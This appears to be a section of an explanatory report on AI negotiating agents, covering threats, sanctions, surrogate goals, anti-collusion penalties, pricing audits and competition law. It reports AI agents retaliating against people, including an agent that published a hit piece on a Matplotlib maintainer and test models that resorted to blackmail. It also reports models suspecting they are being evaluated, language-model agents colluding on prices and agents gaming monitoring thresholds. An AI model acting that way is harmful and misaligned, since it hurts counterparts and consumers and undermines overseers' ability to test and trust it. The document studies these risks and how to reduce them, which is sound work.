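The agents' defections after an apology were closer to spontaneous, because Ufeoshi and colleagues didn't tell them to retaliate. But they invented the original betrayal and gave the agents only two choices, one of which was to defect. Payne's models also chose their own threats, but in a role that invited them. Smith and colleagues mention tests from 2025 in which leading models resorted to blackmail, also in hypothetical situations.

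At least one public case has occurred outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent's account then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

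The rejection and the post are both on the public record. It is much harder to establish whether the agent decided by itself to retaliate, because its anonymous operator could have influenced the post through instructions that outsiders couldn't check. This also wasn't a negotiation in which someone had given the agent a formal power to punish. But the agent could threaten a person's reputation just by publishing, so withholding a "fine" or "report" tool does not remove every means of punishment.

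One case cannot show how often this happens. Private negotiations between companies' agents would rarely become public, and a person who receives a hostile message may not know that an AI wrote it.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI negotiator may threaten less when it detects signs of a test than it would in real use. Bolton and Zwick's anonymous cell addressed a similar problem with human subjects, who might behave differently when the experimenter could see their choices.

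Smith and colleagues point out that safety training could make a model more careful during an evaluation, but that a model could also be less restrained if it realises that nothing it does has real consequences. They gave the assistants neutral job descriptions but did not otherwise control for the suspicion that they were being tested. Their figures could therefore be too low for a model that hides its willingness to threaten, or too high for one that treats the dispute as fiction. The same applies to the wargames, where it is even easier to guess that the conflict isn't real.

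In some tests, AI models now very often suspect that they are being evaluated. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published this figure in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

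A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, but if it voices that suspicion in 96% of tests, it is difficult to find out whether its behaviour changed. Bolton and Zwick could compare equal numbers of observed and anonymous games. In 1,000 tests of such a model, only 40 would be free of voiced suspicion and available for comparison. Those 40 might also involve unusually realistic or simple situations, which could explain a difference in behaviour. The model may also have recognised some of them as tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

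Hiding the experimenter would not solve this problem. The people in the 1995 experiment knew they were in a study and could see that the procedure protected their anonymity. A model has no comparable way to check whether anyone is watching, and telling it that it has privacy could itself look like part of a test. Researchers can still vary how realistic a negotiation looks while keeping the payoffs and tools the same. If a model threatens more often as the negotiation looks more realistic, its results in obvious tests will make it look safer than it is.

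## Which limits on sanctioning can be built in, and how well do they work?

Tests may not reveal how readily an AI negotiator would threaten people in real use, so a builder may prefer to limit what the agent can do. The builder can give it no power to sanction, let it only refuse deals, or leave punishment to a marketplace or regulator.

In experiments with AI agents that set prices or output, penalties reduced collusion more than written instructions did. The best evidence for limiting an agent to refusing offers comes from people, who reached more deals on better terms when they could announce a minimum they couldn't take back.

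### No sanctions

An agent that can't even refuse an offer is like the recipient in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1, for example, almost always kept everything when it played the dictator. Few firms would send an agent that can't refuse to bargain for them unless rules already protected it.

An auction can provide such rules. Suppose three agents want the same hour on a server, which is worth $10, $8 and $5 to their users. Each submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the hour is worth to their users, the first agent wins and pays $8. If it bid $9 instead, it would still pay $8, and if it bid $7, it would lose a $10 hour that it could have bought for $8. Honest bidding is therefore best, and no agent needs to threaten another to get a reasonable price.

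Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions of this type with two language models, 30 times each, and the item always went to the agent that valued it most. Bidding honestly was the best strategy, and one model bid its exact value every time. The other came close but bid its exact value in only 3.3% of trials. Small errors like these could send the item to the wrong buyer when two buyers value it almost equally.

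Albayaydh and Zhao also argue for adding rules to ordinary bargaining between agents. They built a program that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other side receives it. Agents that followed a structured procedure always reached a deal. When agents bargained freely, one model reached a deal about 97% of the time and the other 93.3%. The checks also made outcomes less variable. But the agents could still reject offers, so the results don't show that rules can replace a veto. When three agents had to divide a set of items fairly, only 4.2% of trials succeeded.

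Whoever writes the rules also has to know what good terms look like, which is easier for identical hours of server time than for a five-year supply contract.

### Refusal and binding minimums

To get better offers, an agent that can only refuse has to convince proposers that it will turn down poor ones. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to back down.

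Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs divided €12 in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Each student played 16 rounds, always with a new partner.

In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In a second version, the proposer saw the minimum before making an offer, and the computer blocked any lower offer. In a third version, both players could commit to a minimum at the same time.

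A responder who moves first and cares only about money should demand €10, because the proposer would do no worse by agreeing than by refusing. No responder demanded that much, and most asked for about half. The hidden minimums in the ordinary game were lower and fell over time.

Responders still gained a lot when only they could commit, earning an estimated €5.94 a round by the end of the sessions, compared with €3.63 in the ordinary game. Proposers earned about the same in both, €5.73 with commitment and €5.91 without, so the responders' gain came mostly from additional deals. The two payoffs in the ordinary game add up to about €9.50, which implies that roughly a quarter of the pairs failed to agree. When responders could commit, almost every pair agreed.

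This is encouraging for refusal-only agents. Insisting on a minimum helps an agent only if enough proposers know about it, and publishing it could inform nearly all of them, if they believe it. The laboratory's computer prevented the students from breaking their commitments, but an agent that calls its offer final may be bluffing. A marketplace could solve this by automatically rejecting offers below the agent's minimum.

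Other experiments that Chlaß and Miettinen describe also suggest that commitment helps. Chen and co-authors let responders choose both a minimum and a cost for backing down, and proposers conceded more when backing down was too expensive to be worthwhile. In a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy, both proposers and responders did better in the ultimatum game when they sent a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. An AI negotiator is also a delegate, though its instructions are usually private.

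Commitment is riskier when both sides use it. In the third version, proposers had nothing to gain from committing, because they could wait and match whatever the responder demanded. They committed anyway, but by the final rounds almost everyone in both roles had settled on €5 or €6, so deals rarely failed.

Companies negotiating a price often have no split as obvious as half of €12. Suppose a part costs a supplier $80 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer. If the buyer's agent commits to paying no more than $88 and the supplier's agent commits to charging at least $92, the companies lose a deal worth $20 in total. Agents that could revise their limits might have found a price between the two.

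### Surrogate goals

A limit on one agent's sanctions doesn't stop other agents from threatening it. A surrogate goal is meant to make such threats less harmful. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* with two competitors, Alice and Bob. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

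Bob can prepare for this by telling his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but carrying it out doesn't harm Bob.

Suppose the local market is worth $500 to Bob, the advertisements would cost him $300, and his agent gives in to 30% of such threats. If Alice always carries out a threat that fails, each threat costs Bob an average of $150 from giving in and $210 from the advertisements. If she switches to burning money, Bob saves the $210 but still loses the $150, so surrogate goals don't stop extortion from working.

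Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burned money. Even then, she has no reason to switch, because both threats work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats about advertisements. But if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal, this makes her more likely to run the advertisements.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways to give a language model a surrogate goal:

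- They explained the goal in the prompt.
- They fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples, so that it would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- They split the task into three separate requests. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces. A fresh copy of the conversation, with no mention of surrogate goals, then responds to the rewritten threat.
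- They used the same three steps, but fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

They tested these methods on 101 short scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and they corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in an online directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. A method succeeds if it makes the model give in to the second threat as often as the model originally gave in to the first.

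Fine-tuning came closest, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, so the surrogate goal shouldn't have affected the model's choices. The three-step method changed behaviour in these scenarios by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% if it did not.

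Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026, and did the fine-tuning in April 2024. A current model might follow the simple prompt much better. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers added instructions to correct both problems before they tested surrogate goals.

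No counterpart took part in the experiments, so they show how an agent reacts to a surrogate threat but not whether anyone would choose to make one. Surrogate threats could also make extortion more common. A company that spreads false rumours risks a lawsuit, whereas one that burns its own money probably doesn't. If threatening to burn money works just as well, more companies might try extortion.

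### Penalties from an institution

A marketplace could set penalties in advance and apply them to everyone, instead of letting negotiators fine each other. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach against collusion between language models.

Two firms each made two products and chose how much of each to produce in every round. Such firms can collude without talking by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition for it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised and each dominated a product than they would in competitive equilibrium.

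The study compared three conditions. In the first, the agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, one program checked public market data for signs of collusion, and another imposed penalties according to published rules. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. It could earn credits towards a lower penalty by competing again.

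Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Condition | Average collusion rating | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.8 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect on collusion, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more under it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that designers should rely less on agents' willingness to follow rules and more on making it profitable to follow them.

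The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The first penalty came around the fifth round on average, so in most runs the system corrected firms after they showed signs of collusion instead of deterring them from the start.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence. If p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the cost of that penalty, and G is the extra profit from colluding, then collusion doesn't pay when

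p × S ≥ G.

In the earlier hotel example, colluding earned each hotel $10,000 a week, $6,000 more than competing. With a 20% chance of a penalty each week, the penalty would have to be at least $30,000 to deter them. A fine equal to the whole week's profit would deter them only if the chance of a penalty were at least 60%. A fine of 35% of that profit would not be enough even if it were certain.

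The experiment has two weaknesses. The monitoring program used the same kinds of measures as the final rating, so the firms could have improved their ratings by avoiding whatever triggered penalties, without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. The agents in the third condition also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, which the agents with only a written ban didn't get. Some of the improvement may have come from this feedback.

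Garra compared three other interventions on pairs of price-setting DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The first warned the agents in their prompt that the market was monitored. The second deducted expected damages from each firm's profit. The deduction grew with the firm's accumulated overcharges and with the chance of detection, which rose with prices. The third added another seller that chose prices at random around the old competitive level.

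The results below come from the prompt that stressed profitability.

| Intervention | Average price | Runs above the competitive price | Position between competitive (0) and monopoly (1) price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 0.57 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 0.08 |
| Random new seller | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | −0.37 |

*(The last row uses a lower competitive price, 1.38 instead of 1.47, because a third seller changes the market.)*

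The agents did not know the damages formula, and their notes gave no clear evidence that they had noticed a regulator. They saw only that high prices earned less profit. Deductions averaged under 5% of profit in the last 50 periods, partly because prices had already come down.

Unlike a fixed fine, damages that grow with the overcharge give a cartel a reason to overcharge less. Garra takes this argument for damages from a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington.

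However, a regulator needs to know the competitive price to calculate the overcharge. Garra could derive it from the equations of the simulated market, but nobody has such equations for hotel rooms. Adding a seller doesn't require knowing the competitive price, but someone has to run a real business that competes for customers. Garra considers changing incentives more practical than adding sellers.

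The exact ranking is uncertain because there were only seven runs of one model for each prompt and intervention. Switching to the prompt that mentioned undercutting also lowered prices more than the damages did, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to switch.

### Bans on algorithms that punish rivals

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) proposes banning the punishing strategy itself. Under US law, colluding firms are liable if they have an agreement, and courts usually look for evidence that they communicated. A court can't see a human manager's pricing strategy, so it can't easily tell whether a price cut was meant to punish a rival or to win customers. Harrington argues that this is easier to tell when software sets the price, because investigators can examine the strategy directly.

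They could do this by reading the program's code or by feeding it made-up market data and observing its prices. For example, they could show a hotel's pricing agent two weeks that are identical except that the rival charged $130 in one and $150 in the other. Harrington illustrates the ban with a very simple market, in which the law would prohibit any program whose price depends on a rival's past prices. Harrington doesn't recommend that rule for real markets, where a seller may need rivals' past prices to predict its own sales.

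A workable ban has to catch programs that collude without catching many that compete. Suppose a test flags 80% of colluding programs and 10% of competing ones. If 50 of the 1,000 programs in use are colluding, the test flags 40 of them along with 95 competing ones, so about 70% of the flagged programs are not colluding. Harrington hopes to avoid such errors because programs compete by estimating demand and adjusting quickly to the market, and they can do both without influencing what rivals charge next.

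Recent experiments make this harder. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested programs that reacted to a rival's price rise much as they did to a price cut. Threats therefore probably weren't what kept their prices high, but a test based only on price cuts could still flag them. The proposed ban also wouldn't cover programs that reach high prices without threats, because Harrington defines collusion as the use of a reward-punishment scheme.

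### Audits of prices

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Jason Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that doesn't depend on finding a threat. A regulator could run a statistical test on the data that a seller's algorithm collects, to check whether other prices would have earned noticeably more. A seller fails if it keeps its price at $150 when it would earn noticeably more at $130. An algorithm that optimises its price well can pass if it collects enough data.

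The first version of the audit worked only for algorithms that sometimes tried every possible price. Otherwise, the regulator could not tell what the seller would have earned at prices it never charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* removes this requirement. The regulator considers every market that could have produced the data and assumes the one in which the seller missed the most profit. A seller that hasn't tried enough prices may therefore fail the audit for lack of evidence.

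An algorithm can still pass the refined audit by pretending that its costs are higher than they are. In Hansen and colleagues' simulated market, the sellers had no costs, the competitive price was 40 cents, and the monopoly price was 80 cents. If supplying the product cost each seller c cents, the competitive price would be 40 + 0.75c cents. The sellers could therefore make 80 cents look competitive by pretending that their cost was about 53 cents. A regulator would have to check the sellers' costs as well as their prices.

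### The law in late 2026

American authorities are applying existing law to pricing software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, told companies in September 2026 that they should know what data goes into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' private information.

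In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against hotels in Atlantic City. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current, private data on prices and occupancy to the same pricing platform, knew that their competitors did too, and usually followed the platform's recommendations. The court decided only that these allegations were enough for the case to continue. The Justice Department also reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case over RealPage's rent-setting software.

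These cases involve shared software and private data, so they don't settle whether firms are liable when separate programs learn to keep prices high just by responding to each other's prices. Harrington thought courts were unlikely to find this unlawful under existing US law, because the programs would have coordinated only through their prices.

New legislation may also face constitutional challenges. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting.

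European law has a similar gap. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements does not adequately cover programs that learn to coordinate prices without human input. Harrington has since developed an economic test for agreements among competitors to adopt the same outside company's algorithm. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* explains that under such an agreement, the algorithm should set higher prices as more firms adopt it, and adopters should charge more on average than other firms. This test also depends on an agreement between firms, so it doesn't close the gap Brambilla describes.

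The EU may also be able to use its rules on dominant firms. According to *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, guidelines adopted in September 2026 allow shared pricing algorithms to count as evidence that several firms are dominant together. Dominance alone isn't illegal, so regulators would still have to prove that the firms abused it.

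### Identity and disputes

Penalties and reputations work only if others can recognise an agent when it comes back. A supplier can't avoid a buyer's agent that cheated last month if the agent returns under a new name. Likewise, an agent that always refuses unfair offers will keep receiving them from proposers who don't recognise it.

Penalties are also weaker when an agent's owner can cheaply open a new account. If a marketplace suspends an agent for a month but the owner can open another account for $50, the suspension costs the owner little more than $50. A marketplace could prevent this by verifying the company behind each agent or by holding a deposit from which it can take fines.

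Agent2Agent, the standard for messages between agents, provides part of what such a system needs. Each agent has an Agent Card describing what it can do, and version 1.0 introduced signed cards to make impersonation harder. A signature can help show who issued a card, but not whether the agent keeps its promises. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a broader 2025 proposal by Tomašev and co-authors for permanent cryptographic identities, unalterable transaction records, and contracts that software can check.

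The same recognition makes targeted retaliation possible. If a scheduling agent reports a research group for missing its microscope bookings, the group can take revenge only if it knows who reported it. A marketplace could make revenge harder by keeping agents' identities to itself and showing counterparts only a rating, as Kamei and Tabero did by changing players' labels every round. But it would have to stop agents from using ratings as a weapon, as some of Smith and colleagues' assistants did with professional reviews.

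Hiding identities from competitors may help customers too. Harrington notes that personalised prices make it harder for sellers to monitor each other, and so to punish a secret discount. But customers may also find prices harder to compare.

When a deal goes wrong, an agent's user needs somewhere to complain. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that companies such as PayPal already use the Agent2Agent standard in systems where agents transact. The standard tracks the stages of a task, but those records won't settle every dispute. If a buyer's agent says that half the valves arrived broken and the supplier's agent denies it, a record that both agents accepted the order won't show who is right. Someone has to examine the evidence and decide who pays.

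The log in *Institutional AI* would help with appeals against penalties, because it records the rule, the evidence and the penalty each time the system acts. A central log is harder to set up across companies. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that the companies may have no authority they all trust, and that privacy law may limit what they can share.

Even a reliable identity may be a poor guide to future behaviour, because a company can replace the model or rewrite its instructions without changing the agent's name. A marketplace that rates agents might therefore need to reset or discount an agent's rating after a major update, or at least tell counterparts about the update.
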